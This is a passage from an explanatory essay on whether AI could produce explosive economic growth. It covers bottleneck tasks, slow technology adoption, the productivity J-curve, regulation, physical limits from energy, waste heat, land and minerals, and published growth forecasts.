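At an automation rate of 17 percent a year, people's share of tasks would fall from 19 percent to 1 percent in about 16 years, with explosive growth throughout. Every remaining task would still be essential, but each year there would be fewer of them and more people to do each one. The required automation rate varies only by a factor of two within this range of σ, while forecasts of the actual rate range from about 2 percent a year to more than 40. Evidence of how quickly machines are taking over the work people still do would therefore do more to settle the argument than better estimates of σ.

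### Work that growth might not need

The analysis so far assumes that every task is essential. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, drops that assumption in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He calls a task a bottleneck if output cannot grow indefinitely unless the task expands too or becomes infinitely valuable. Producing energy, growing food and doing science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

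The model assumes that computers, controlling machines where necessary, can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Machines therefore eventually do all the bottleneck work. If people alone did one bottleneck task, its output would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew. An extra unit of that output would become more and more valuable, until it was worth using even a huge amount of computing power to produce it. Supplementary work never becomes that valuable, so people may go on doing it forever without slowing growth.

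Baumol's disease is then temporary. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, human labour adds to output but no longer limits it, and output grows as fast as computing power. If computers also do research:

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

If β were 3.1, output would grow about a third faster than computing power. Labour's share of income would fall towards zero, because nobody would pay a worker more than it costs to have a computer do the same job.

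Restrepo concludes that this need not lead to an explosion, since output can explode only if computing power does. But this conclusion depends on the model's assumption that computing power grows at a given rate, regardless of output. If firms instead spent a fixed share of output on computers, more output would buy more computing power, which would raise output by a larger percentage. With β at 3.1, growth would then be hyperbolic unless computers became steadily harder to make.

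In a published reply, *Discussion*, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also object to taking computing power as given, but they worry more that its growth will slow. Annual improvement in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–18, though improvement in the chips used for AI has held up longer. They add that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit output even if human labour did not. Automation could also stall for a long time if computers remained more expensive than people for some tasks.

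They also question whether machines can replace work whose value depends on a person doing it. Sports fans, for example, want to see human effort, and a robot race would not give them that, however much computing power it used. This objection matters less for growth than it first appears because, as Thompson and colleagues acknowledge, growth can continue without limit as long as machines can do enough of the work to sustain it, even if they cannot do all of it. The remaining human tasks hold back the economy only if people cannot do without more of what those tasks produce.

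Which tasks become bottlenecks depends partly on people's tastes, which change with income. Thompson and his co-authors point out that people spend a larger share of their money on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. If they want human attention from these services, work that looks supplementary today could become a bottleneck. Restrepo responds that most people would accept a machine if it were good enough. He suggests that few parents would refuse a much better diagnosis for their sick child because it lacked a human touch. That seems right for diagnosis, but it is less obvious for a nursery or a nursing home, where attention is much of what people are paying for.

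### Bottlenecks inside research

Research also consists of many tasks, and AI could speed up some of them enormously without speeding up the others. Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the 2019 task model, argued in 2025 that such bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when it automates research and development. He observes that computers already invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

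The formula for unlimited output also applies to research, with s as a share of research costs. The table shows how much research output would rise if AI did part of the work with infinite productivity and the rest did not change.

| Share of research costs that AI takes over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |

Diminishing returns to research shrink these gains further. With β at 3.1, a permanent tenfold increase in research would eventually make TFP about twice as high as it would otherwise be, and a permanent increase of a third would make it about 10 percent higher. Neither would change the long-run growth rate. To do that, AI would have to keep taking over more of the research process, or the remaining parts would have to keep expanding.

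As AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck is likely to move to later ones, such as testing and checking. Suppose AI saves a scientist eight hours in a 40-hour week. If only the scientist's time limited the remaining work, spending those eight hours on it would allow 25 percent more research. But if the limit is laboratory space, equipment or money for trials, the extra hours may mostly produce more untested hypotheses.

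Research could still advance while the list of untested ideas grew. A scientist with a hundred ideas can test the ten most promising, and if AI is good at picking them, each experiment becomes more valuable even if the number of experiments stays the same. Robots could also ease the shortage of experiments by running some of them. The research bottleneck would then depend on progress in automating physical work, just as bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy do.

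Some experiments take a fixed amount of time however many robots are available. If a drug needs two years of design and eight years of trials, instant design would bring it to patients in eight years instead of ten. Companies could run many more trials at once and produce many more new drugs each year, but each round of trials would still take eight years. Where discoveries build on one another, that delay limits how quickly research can speed itself up, unless scientists learn to predict the results.

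## How fast firms and institutions can take up new technology

An invention adds to output only once people use it. A firm that buys an AI system may have to rearrange its work, retrain its staff, learn which of the system's answers to trust and wait for a regulator's permission. An absorption limit is a limit on how fast firms, workers and institutions can put new technology to use, and it could slow growth even if AI could do every task.

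A limit on how much change people can manage in a year could also explain why US growth has been so stable, since growth would stay about the same whatever inventors produced. If growth depended mainly on the supply of inventions, electricity and computers should have changed it more noticeably. If this limit is what determines growth, AI would add to the stock of unused inventions without making output grow faster.

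Among economists, Tyler Cowen comes closest to this position in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). He is optimistic about the models, but points out that government and other slow-moving sectors already make up a big part of the economy, and that Baumol's cost disease tends to increase their share. If AI produced ten times as many good drug ideas, the speed of regulatory approval would still limit how many new drugs reached patients. When people work with AI, their own limits soon constrain the results, so much of a better model's extra intelligence is wasted. Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point, and he repeated the estimate in a keynote speech, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

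Matt Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu, *The Great Inflection?*, that "a billion little bottlenecks" would together probably prevent explosive growth, though no single one would. Examples include building permits, professional licences, crops that need a season to grow, and jobs that a robot could learn only at an apprentice's pace because nobody has written down how to do them.

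The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that use of AI lags decades behind invention where mistakes are dangerous. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. They also think this limit may change, because it depends partly on what institutions choose to do. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for instance, they want to know whether testing could be faster.

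### Why factories were slow to electrify

Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. Around 1900, nearly twenty years after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied no more than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half (David, 1990). According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), factories took fifty years, from 1880 to 1930, to replace steam engines and shafts with a motor on each machine.

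David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay in electrifying factories to old plants that still worked, rather than to ignorance. Suppose an old plant costs $80 per unit of output to run, while a new electric plant costs $60 to run and $30 to build. Anyone starting from nothing should build the electric plant. But an owner who already has the old one saves $10 a unit by keeping it, and would switch only when the old plant wore out or electricity became cheaper.

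Electricity became cheaper after about 1914, partly because utilities escaped regulation by town governments and could build networks over larger areas. Wages also rose sharply after mass immigration from Europe ended, which gave manufacturers another reason to modernise. Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year for three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries.

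This history is good evidence that a valuable technology can take forty years to pay off. It is much weaker evidence for a limit on how much change people can handle in a year, because manufacturers reorganised quickly once doing so was profitable. AI software also runs on computers that most firms already have, so fewer owners need to scrap a building to use it. Robots may require more rebuilding, since most workplaces are designed for human workers.

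### Adoption lags across countries

The economist Diego Comin and several co-authors have measured delays for many technologies at once. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Comin and Martí Mestieri later put the average at 42 years for 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022). The latest estimate, from Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, is 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average hides a huge range:

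| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 117 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Most of the countries in the data are poor, so the 41-year average is not a forecast for AI in the United States. For advanced economies alone, Fink and colleagues' fitted trend line implies a lag of 39 years for a technology invented in 1820 and 10 years for one invented in 2020.

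The recent figures probably exaggerate how much faster adoption has become. The data end in 2023, so they cannot include a country that will take 40 years to adopt something invented in 2009. A 4G network is also an upgrade to an existing phone system, and the data count everyone living within range, whether or not they use it. Solar power had a longer lag than electricity. Still, the figures are no evidence that people are falling further behind new technology.

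The lag also measures only when a technology first arrives, and widespread use comes later. Developing economies use the average technology only about half as intensively as advanced economies do. Firms may likewise buy their first AI subscription years before they change how they work.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm costs money before it brings any benefit, and national accounts miss much of what that money buys. A firm with 100 employees might have ten of them spend two years rebuilding its procedures around a new technology. If sales drop by 10 percent while the payroll stays the same, measured productivity falls, because statisticians don't count the new procedures as output even though they are valuable. If the ten then go back to their old work and the new procedures raise sales to 20 percent above where they started, measured productivity rises by a third, from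 90 to 120 percent of its original level.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named the effect after the shape of this path. They estimate that counting such hidden investment would put American TFP 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years. That is a lot compared with normal TFP growth, but far too little to hide explosive growth.

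Weak productivity figures fit the J-curve, in which gains come later, but they also fit a technology that never raises productivity. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, notes that US labour productivity rose by only 0.2 percent in a year after the San Francisco Fed removed the effect of people and machines working harder. That could be the low point of the J-curve or a lack of progress.

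Spending on reorganisation helps tell the two apart, since the J-curve requires firms to be investing now. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman Sachs analysts found this spending growing more slowly than it did during the computer boom of the 1990s. A survey by the Atlanta Fed implies that American firms will spend about $280 billion on it in 2026, a little under 1 percent of GDP. Even if they had spent nothing in 2025 and statisticians missed the whole amount, counting it would raise growth for the year by less than one percentage point. The slow growth in spending suggests that the large gains, if they come, are still some way off.

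### Whether slow adoption caps growth or delays it

Suppose a technology raises output by half once everyone uses it. It adds about 1.6 percentage points a year to growth if adoption takes 25 years and about 4.1 points if adoption takes ten, but output ends up at the same level in both cases.

Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then slowing again as the last users adopt. If the share of users rises this way from 5 to 95 percent in 25 years, the technology adds about half a percentage point to growth at the start and 2.4 points at the midpoint. Growth in the first few years would therefore be a poor predictor of peak growth.

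A single technology can raise the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate, however fast it spreads. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which stopped raising productivity growth once everyone had it. The paper contrasts it with the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which made research more productive. Baily and Kane (2026) see suggestive evidence that generative AI resembles both, which would mean a continuing stream of inventions. Whether slow adoption limits growth would then depend on whether the next invention has to wait for earlier ones to spread.

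| What arrives | Added growth if adoption takes 25 years | Added growth if adoption takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| A single technology | 1.6 points for 25 years, then none | 4.1 points for 10 years, then none |
| A new technology every 10 years | 4.1 points, after a 25-year build-up | 4.1 points permanently |
| A new technology each time the last one has fully spread | 1.6 points permanently | 4.1 points permanently |

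If a new technology arrives every ten years regardless of how quickly firms adopt earlier ones, slow adoption only delays growth. Firms are always taking up two or three technologies at once, and the technologies' contributions to growth add up to the same 4.1 points. Output is about a quarter lower than it would be with faster adoption, but it grows at the same rate.

Slow adoption caps growth if each technology has to wait for the last one to spread. This could happen because sales of one technology pay for the next, or because inventors learn what to improve by watching people use it. The feedback loops that could make growth explosive partly depend on adoption in this way, since extra output has to pay for more chips, robots and research. An AI company that uses its own models to improve its software can complete the loop much faster, because it doesn't need to wait for hospitals or builders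 to adopt its technology.

Growth might also hit a cap if firms could cope with only one reorganisation at a time. But a firm that reorganises every 25 years can go straight to the best technology available. Many developing countries did this with telephones, and Fink and colleagues find that they use 4G about 35 percent more intensively than advanced economies do, having skipped much of the older landline network. The technology in use would then trail the best available by some number of years, and:

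growth from technology in use = growth of the best technology × (1 − yearly change in the lag)

If the lag between invention and adoption is constant, the technology in use improves at the same rate as the best available technology, even if the lag is 25 years. If AI cut the lag from 25 years to 10 over 15 years, growth from technology would double during that period and then return to its earlier rate.

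Slow adoption could hold growth at 2 percent permanently only if the lag between the best technology and the technology in use kept getting longer. Suppose the best technology improved by 10 percent a year while the technology in use improved by 2 percent. The lag would grow by about 0.8 years every year. After half a century, it would be 40 years longer, and the productivity gap between the two would have widened more than 40-fold. Firms would be passing up larger and larger gains, and it would take very strong obstacles to stop them all from acting on those gains. Slow adoption therefore seems more likely to delay faster growth than to prevent it permanently.

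A delay can still be decisive for forecasts. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) predict that AI will affect growth with "long and variable lags". They consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than double digits. Even 4.7 percent a year would double output in 15 years. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

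### Economies that changed much faster

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and China each grew by roughly 8 to 10 percent a year for two decades or more. Within one working life, families moved from farms to factories and then to offices, and schools, banks, laws and cities changed with them. People and institutions can evidently absorb far more change than 2 percent annual growth requires.

In one scenario from Anthropic, US growth reaches 15.4 percent a year. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle compares that with China's rise over a quarter of a century, but China's growth was closer to 10 percent a year. Over 25 years, growth of 10 percent would multiply output by 11, and growth of 15.4 percent would multiply it by 36.

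Catch-up growth is easier than frontier growth because other countries have already made the mistakes. A South Korean company building a steelworks in 1970 could buy proven equipment, learn from Japanese engineers and see from richer countries that steel would be in demand. It also had few old plants to protect. These advantages run out as a country catches up, which takes about 35 years if it starts with a tenth of American income per person and grows by 9 percent a year while the United States grows by 2 percent.

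Clancy accepts that growth has sometimes reached double digits but points out that a sudden influx of intelligence did not cause it. This is a fair objection to using East Asia as evidence that AI would produce so many inventions. It matters less for adoption, which is mostly copying, even at the frontier. Once one insurance company has worked out how to handle claims with AI, its rivals can hire the people who did it. Firms at the frontier cannot copy the first successful use, however, and finding it may take years of failed projects.

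The United States itself grew even faster during the Second World War. According to official figures, output grew by 17 to 19 percent in each year from 1941 to 1943, or by more than 60 percent over the three years. American factories built about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, and car makers switched from civilian cars to weapons. Rules, contracts and habits changed within months, when they would normally have taken years.

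But the government was buying a short list of products that engineers already knew how to make, and it did not need to persuade consumers to want them. Millions of people had still been unemployed in 1940, so much of the growth came from putting them to work. Output then fell by more than a tenth in 1946 as the government stopped buying weapons. The war is evidence that institutions can move very fast when nearly everyone agrees on the goal, but people are unlikely to agree as widely about a technology that could take their jobs.

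### Regulation, resistance and competition

Rules can delay growth or cap it. A two-year safety review makes every product two years late, but the number of new products can still grow without limit. If the agency has staff to review only fifty products a year, no more than fifty can be approved each year, and the other inventions have to wait. A law that reserves a job for people has a stronger effect, because it can make that work a lasting limit on growth even when AI is able to do it.

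Some of this resistance is already visible. Kapoor and his co-authors mention bans on legal advice from AI and opposition to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Workers can also resist without a law. Fortune cites a survey of 2,400 office workers in which 29 percent admitted to sabotaging their company's AI plans, though both firms behind the survey gain from AI adoption and one sells AI to businesses.

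Caution is sometimes justified, too. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. If hospitals had waited for independent testing, they would have adopted the tool more slowly without losing anything.

In their debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed mainly about whether obstacles like these would prevent explosive growth. They assumed AI that can do most or all human work, and counted growth as explosive only if it lasted at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

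Besiroglu argued that earlier machines automated small parts of production and forced firms to make expensive changes to the rest. In his view, AI that could do whatever a person can would take over many tasks at once and fit into existing processes. This is a strong reply to the electricity example. Factories had to be redesigned around motors, but firms already know how to give work to a new employee, and a sufficiently capable AI could read the same manuals and use the same software. AI systems in 2026 can do this only for some jobs, so firms still have to work out which jobs and check the results.

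Besiroglu also argued that the gains from AI would be large enough to make people remove the rules or get around them. The cost of training an AI model of a given capability was falling by about 60 percent a year, so a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $10,000 ten years later. Governments could hardly stop people from building it. But they could still stop a hospital, bank or airline from using it, and most output comes from organisations that cannot ignore the law. Besiroglu conceded that regulation had probably slowed nuclear power and human genetic engineering, and was not confident either way about AI.

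Clancy replied that the reward for removing bottlenecks has been rising for a century without speeding up economic growth. Clancy also objected that some of Besiroglu's points assume what they are meant to support. For example, if AI is powerful enough to reshape politics in its owners' favour, it must already have overcome many of the bottlenecks in dispute. By the end of the exchange, Besiroglu considered anything from 25 to 75 percent a reasonable estimate of the chance of explosive growth.

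Competition makes the obstacles on Clancy's list less serious than the list suggests, at least in some industries, because new firms have no old procedures to defend. If firms built around AI started with 1 percent of a market of fixed size and doubled their sales every year, they would have more than half of it within six years, whether or not their older rivals changed. That cannot happen where customers have little choice or the state pays, as in much of health care, schooling and government. Cowen also expects these sectors to be the slowest.

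Countries also compete. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 10 percent a year while the other grows by 2 percent, the first is more than twice as large after ten years. Few governments would be comfortable with a rival pulling that far ahead, especially if the extra output could pay for weapons. Yet the adoption data show that such pressure often fails. Many countries took generations to adopt railways and electricity while their neighbours grew rich. Among technologies invented before 1990, developing countries fell further behind in how intensively they used the newer ones. Rivalry makes it unlikely that every country will hold AI back for long, but a particular country may still adopt it slowly.

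### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

AI might speed up its own adoption. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's old systems, teach new users how to use it, and help managers redesign their procedures. It also reaches customers over the internet, without new wires or roads. Despite doubts about its effect on growth, Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity did.

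Fast adoption would still add little to growth if most people used AI only occasionally. Suppose one worker in six used it every day and became 20 percent more productive, while nobody else used it enough to affect their output. Output per worker would rise by about 3 percent. If that rise took four years, it would add about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth.

Larger gains would require more people to use AI daily, or firms to rebuild their procedures around it. Firms can instead add AI to their old procedures, as many factories at first did with electric motors. AI can help a firm plan the rebuilding, but the firm still has to bear the cost before the benefits arrive.

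## How physical limits bound the speed and length of a boom

Even if firms adopted every invention at once, the time needed to run experiments and build things like power stations would limit how fast output could grow. Finite supplies of land, minerals and energy, including sunlight, would limit how long it could keep growing. But if these supplies constrained growth only after output had risen a hundredfold, the boom would still be enormous.

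### The shortest time between generations

Most models of explosive growth assume that each improvement immediately speeds up the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) drops this assumption. An AI system has to design and train its successor before the successor can start on the next one, and Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Suppose each generation of machines doubles output. The first takes eight years to build, the second four, the third two, and so on. Output would then double infinitely many times within 16 years. Now suppose no generation can take less than two years. Output reaches eight times its starting level after 14 years, then doubles every two years. Growth accelerates at first, then stays at 41 percent a year.

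The final growth rate depends on the shortest possible generation time:

| Shortest generation time | Growth per year if each generation doubles output |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 300% |
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 5 years | 15% |
| 10 years | 7% |

A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite output in a finite time, but not explosive growth. If each generation multiplied output by more than the last, growth would keep accelerating. Ord thinks it plausible that each generation would instead raise output by the same percentage, which would produce fast exponential growth until the technology approached its limits.

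The cycles that improve AI vary greatly in length. In Ord's examples, rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, while improving a model's main training run takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, could take decades. Ord expects the fastest cycles to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones advance too. For the whole economy, the important cycles also include building factories and power stations.

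### Building and testing

Long construction times don't cap growth by themselves, because builders can start early, but they then have to build for a much larger economy than the present one. If capacity grows at an annual rate g and a plant takes T years to build, the capacity under construction must equal (1 + g)^T − 1 times the capacity already running.

| Time to build | Under construction at 3% growth | Under construction at 30% growth |
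|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 30% |
| 3 years | 9% | 120% |
| 8 years | 27% | 716% |

Solar farms can take about a year to build, chip factories about three, and nuclear plants eight or more. An economy growing 30 percent a year on nuclear power would need seven times as much capacity under construction as in operation, so it would probably use power sources that are faster to build. In Binder's estimates of how fast machines could reproduce, construction delays added only 0.1 to 0.2 years to the doubling time. Erdil and Besiroglu also find that investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly.

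Solar power already grows at an explosive rate. Generation rose by 30 percent in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), but solar supplied only 8.7 percent of the world's electricity, and total energy supply rose by 1.7 percent. At that pace, solar generation would match the world's current electricity generation in a little over nine years. Grids and storage would have to keep up, but they are now growing more slowly than generation.

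Experiments that build on one another are harder to speed up. If each round of drug trials takes eight years, twelve successive rounds fit in a century but only one in a decade, so a decade of 30 percent growth could hardly bring a century's worth of medical progress. The same applies to breeding trees or studying how people age. These delays would slow the growth of total output only if such fields were bottlenecks for the rest of the economy.

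### How many doublings of energy use are left

The world used slightly more than 600 exajoules of energy in 2025 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). About 5.47 million exajoules of sunlight reach the Earth each year, according to Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. That is about 9,100 times as much, and the number of doublings between the two is:

log₂(5,470,000 / 600) = 13.2

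If energy use grew 3 percent a year, it would double every 23 years and match all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 310 years. At 30 percent growth, it would reach that level in 35 years.

Heat would become a problem much sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Waste heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, according to Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. This is tiny compared with the 2.7 watts from human greenhouse gases or the 340 watts of incoming sunlight reported in NASA's *Earth's Energy Budget*. With the present atmosphere and reflectivity, Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming is:

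warming in °C = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Q is waste heat in watts per square metre, 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs in the same units, and 288 is the average surface temperature in kelvins. The fourth root appears because the heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. The table assumes the energy comes from fuels or nuclear reactions.

| Energy use (today = 1) | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Warming from waste heat |
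|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 9 | 0.1°C |
| 100 | 156 | 18 | 1.1°C |
| 1,000 | 234 | 26 | 11°C |
| 9,100 | 308 | 35 | 71°C |

These figures leave out greenhouse gases and any further changes in the climate, so Balbi and Lingam consider the formula an underestimate of warming. They cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6°C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Waste heat alone would cause that much warming once energy use reached about 550 times today's level, which would take 24 years at 30 percent growth a year.

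Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. But the ground absorbs only 48 percent of incoming sunlight. If panels turned a quarter of that into electricity and covered a tenth of all land, they would supply about 32 times today's energy use. Energy use growing 30 percent a year would reach that level in only 13 years.

Solar panels in space could collect much more energy. Energy use could double 44 times from today's level before reaching the Sun's full output, which would take 117 years at 30 percent annual growth. People would have to use most of that energy away from Earth, because sending it down would heat the planet. Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits expansion. The volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, so its growth rate would fall to 3 percent a year after one century and 1 percent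 after three centuries.

AI still uses little energy. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that data centres used 788 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 2.4 percent of the world's electricity. That is about half a percent of total energy supply. If their consumption grew by 25 percent a year, it would equal the world's present energy use in 24 years. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if all energy demand grew by 15 percent a year, the pace they give for AI's electricity use, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. The calculation illustrates compounding but is a poor forecast, because a small industry can grow by 15 percent a year for much longer than total energy use can.

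### How far output can rise without more energy

The Energy Institute reports that over 75 years the world economy grew 14-fold while energy demand grew sixfold, so output per unit of energy rose 2.3-fold, or about 1.1 percent a year. The recent rate is 2 percent, according to its *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026). If that rate continued, the economy could grow by 2 percent a year with no extra energy.

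A decade of 30 percent growth on a fixed energy supply would require output per unit of energy to rise 14-fold. Part of that rise is feasible, because the world wastes about two-thirds of its energy supply as heat. An electric car, for example, needs less than a third as much energy as a petrol car. Eliminating all this waste would allow output to triple, enough for about four years of growth at 30 percent.

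Going further would mean getting more from each unit of useful energy, with better insulation or more efficient chips, or spending a larger share of income on things that need little energy. Nobody knows how far either could go. Software and entertainment could keep improving with little extra energy, but an economy with a hundred times as many robots, buildings and vehicles would almost certainly need much more.

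### Land, fuels and minerals

Land leaves less room for growth than energy does. Erdil and Besiroglu put urban and built-up land at about 1.5 million square kilometres, out of 100 million that are habitable. If built-up land had to expand in proportion to output, it would cover all habitable land once output had grown 67-fold, which would take 16 years at 30 percent a year. Taller buildings would allow more growth than this, but keeping land for farms and forests would allow less.

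Fuels run out quickly when energy use grows exponentially. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium would last more than 1,000 years at today's total rate of energy use, but about 119 years if use grew by 3 percent a year and 22 years if it grew by 30 percent. Larger deposits would add little time. Deuterium, a form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors, would last 26 billion years at today's rate but 87 years at 30 percent growth. Waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable long before the deuterium ran out.

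Recycling can stretch the supply of metals, but it helps much less when growth is fast. Suppose goods last 20 years and manufacturers then recover all the metal in them. At 3 percent growth, recycling could cover 55 percent of the metal needed for new goods. At 30 percent growth, it could cover only half a percent, because production would be 190 times as large as when the old goods were made. Explosive growth would depend almost entirely on new mines, or on replacing scarce metals with common ones.

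### What happens when an input cannot grow

Growth does not stop abruptly when land or energy becomes scarce. The scarce input first becomes more expensive, and what happens next depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Suppose inputs that cannot grow earn 5 percent of income, all other inputs grow freely, and total factor productivity (TFP) doesn't change. Their share of income becomes:

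share = 5% × (output relative to today)^((1 − σ)/σ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the fixed inputs and everything else.

| σ | Fixed inputs' share after output doubles | Highest possible output (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20 |
| 1 | 5% | No ceiling |
| 2 | 3.5% | No ceiling |

If σ is below 1, the owners of scarce land and energy take a growing share of income until it reaches 100 percent and output stops growing. Rents would rise well before output reached its ceiling, which would give some warning. Higher rents would also reward anyone who found a substitute for the scarce resource. Fertiliser and better seeds, for example, have partly substituted for farmland.

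If σ is 1, a fixed input slows growth but may not stop it from accelerating. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of feedback through technology, growth is still hyperbolic after full automation if fixed inputs earn less than about 32 percent of income. Roodman also finds that giving natural resources a 10 percent weight in production dampens an explosion but doesn't prevent it.

A boom can end in collapse if production uses up a resource it depends on. Roodman starts from a simulation in which output explodes around 1800, then makes resources a stock that renews itself by 0.1 percent a year and shrinks as output rises. The slow renewal makes the take-off happen about 1,000 years earlier. But output then consumes resources far faster than they renew, and it falls to zero because nothing can be produced without them.

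Roodman hopes this simulation is unrealistic, partly because nobody in it responds to scarcity. In a real economy, higher prices would slow extraction and encourage people to find substitutes. But prices protect a resource only if someone charges for its use, and a stable climate has no owner to do that. The simulation shows that a limit can make output collapse rather than level off, but it doesn't show that collapse is likely.

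### Whether the limits rule out a tenfold faster economy

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it unlikely that land, energy or slow investment would block explosive growth. They estimate that there is room for about a 100-fold expansion on land and a 1,000-fold expansion in energy. Their energy calculation understates the sunlight reaching Earth about fourfold and overstates energy use about twofold, so it underestimates the room for expansion. But even 1,000-fold is too high as a practical limit, because that much energy from fuels or reactors would warm the planet by 11°C.

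A 100-fold rise in output is more defensible. Solar panels on a tenth of the land could supply 32 times today's energy as electricity, and each unit of electricity might do roughly three times as much work as a unit of fuel because less is wasted. At 30 percent growth a year, output would rise 100-fold in less than 18 years. Physical limits therefore allow explosive growth on Earth, but probably for no more than about two decades unless each unit of output comes to need much less energy and land.

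Erdil and Besiroglu's case is weaker on whether growth could become that fast. They point out that explosive growth would be only twice the 15 percent a year that China once reached. But China could buy machines, ore and oil from other countries, whereas the world would have to produce everything it used. Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate a 40 percent chance that a new bottleneck would appear before growth sped up tenfold, then settle on a substantially lower figure. The 40 percent is little more than a guess, because it comes from a single precedent, the limit that population growth placed on the last acceleration.

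Milder accelerations could last much longer. Output would take 48 years to rise 100-fold at 10 percent growth and 117 years at 4 percent. Energy and land would therefore seriously hinder many decades of explosive growth, but they would hardly affect a doubling of the growth rate this century.

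## Forecasts to mid-century and the evidence so far

Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to tens of points. Many of the forecasters use similar economics but differ over how much work AI will be able to do, how much of that work firms will give it, and whether the gains will lead to further gains.

### Small and large estimates from one formula

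The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on a rule from growth accounting, that a cost saving raises total factor productivity (TFP) in proportion to the share of the economy it affects:

TFP gain = share of work AI could help with × share of that work where using AI pays × saving in total cost

Acemoglu set the first share at 20 percent and the second at 23 percent. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by 27 percent on the tasks it helped with. Labour is about half the cost of those tasks, so the total saving was 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two shares by this saving gives 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would rise somewhat faster because firms would also invest more, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* puts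 Acemoglu's estimate for GDP at 0.12 percentage points a year.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). That is 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's figure. The gap comes from different assumptions about adoption and about how many tasks firms can profitably automate. The formula multiplies these inputs, so moderate changes in them are enough to produce it. The first row of the table shows Acemoglu's inputs, and the other two show illustrative inputs that would give the two ends of Aghion and Bunel's range.

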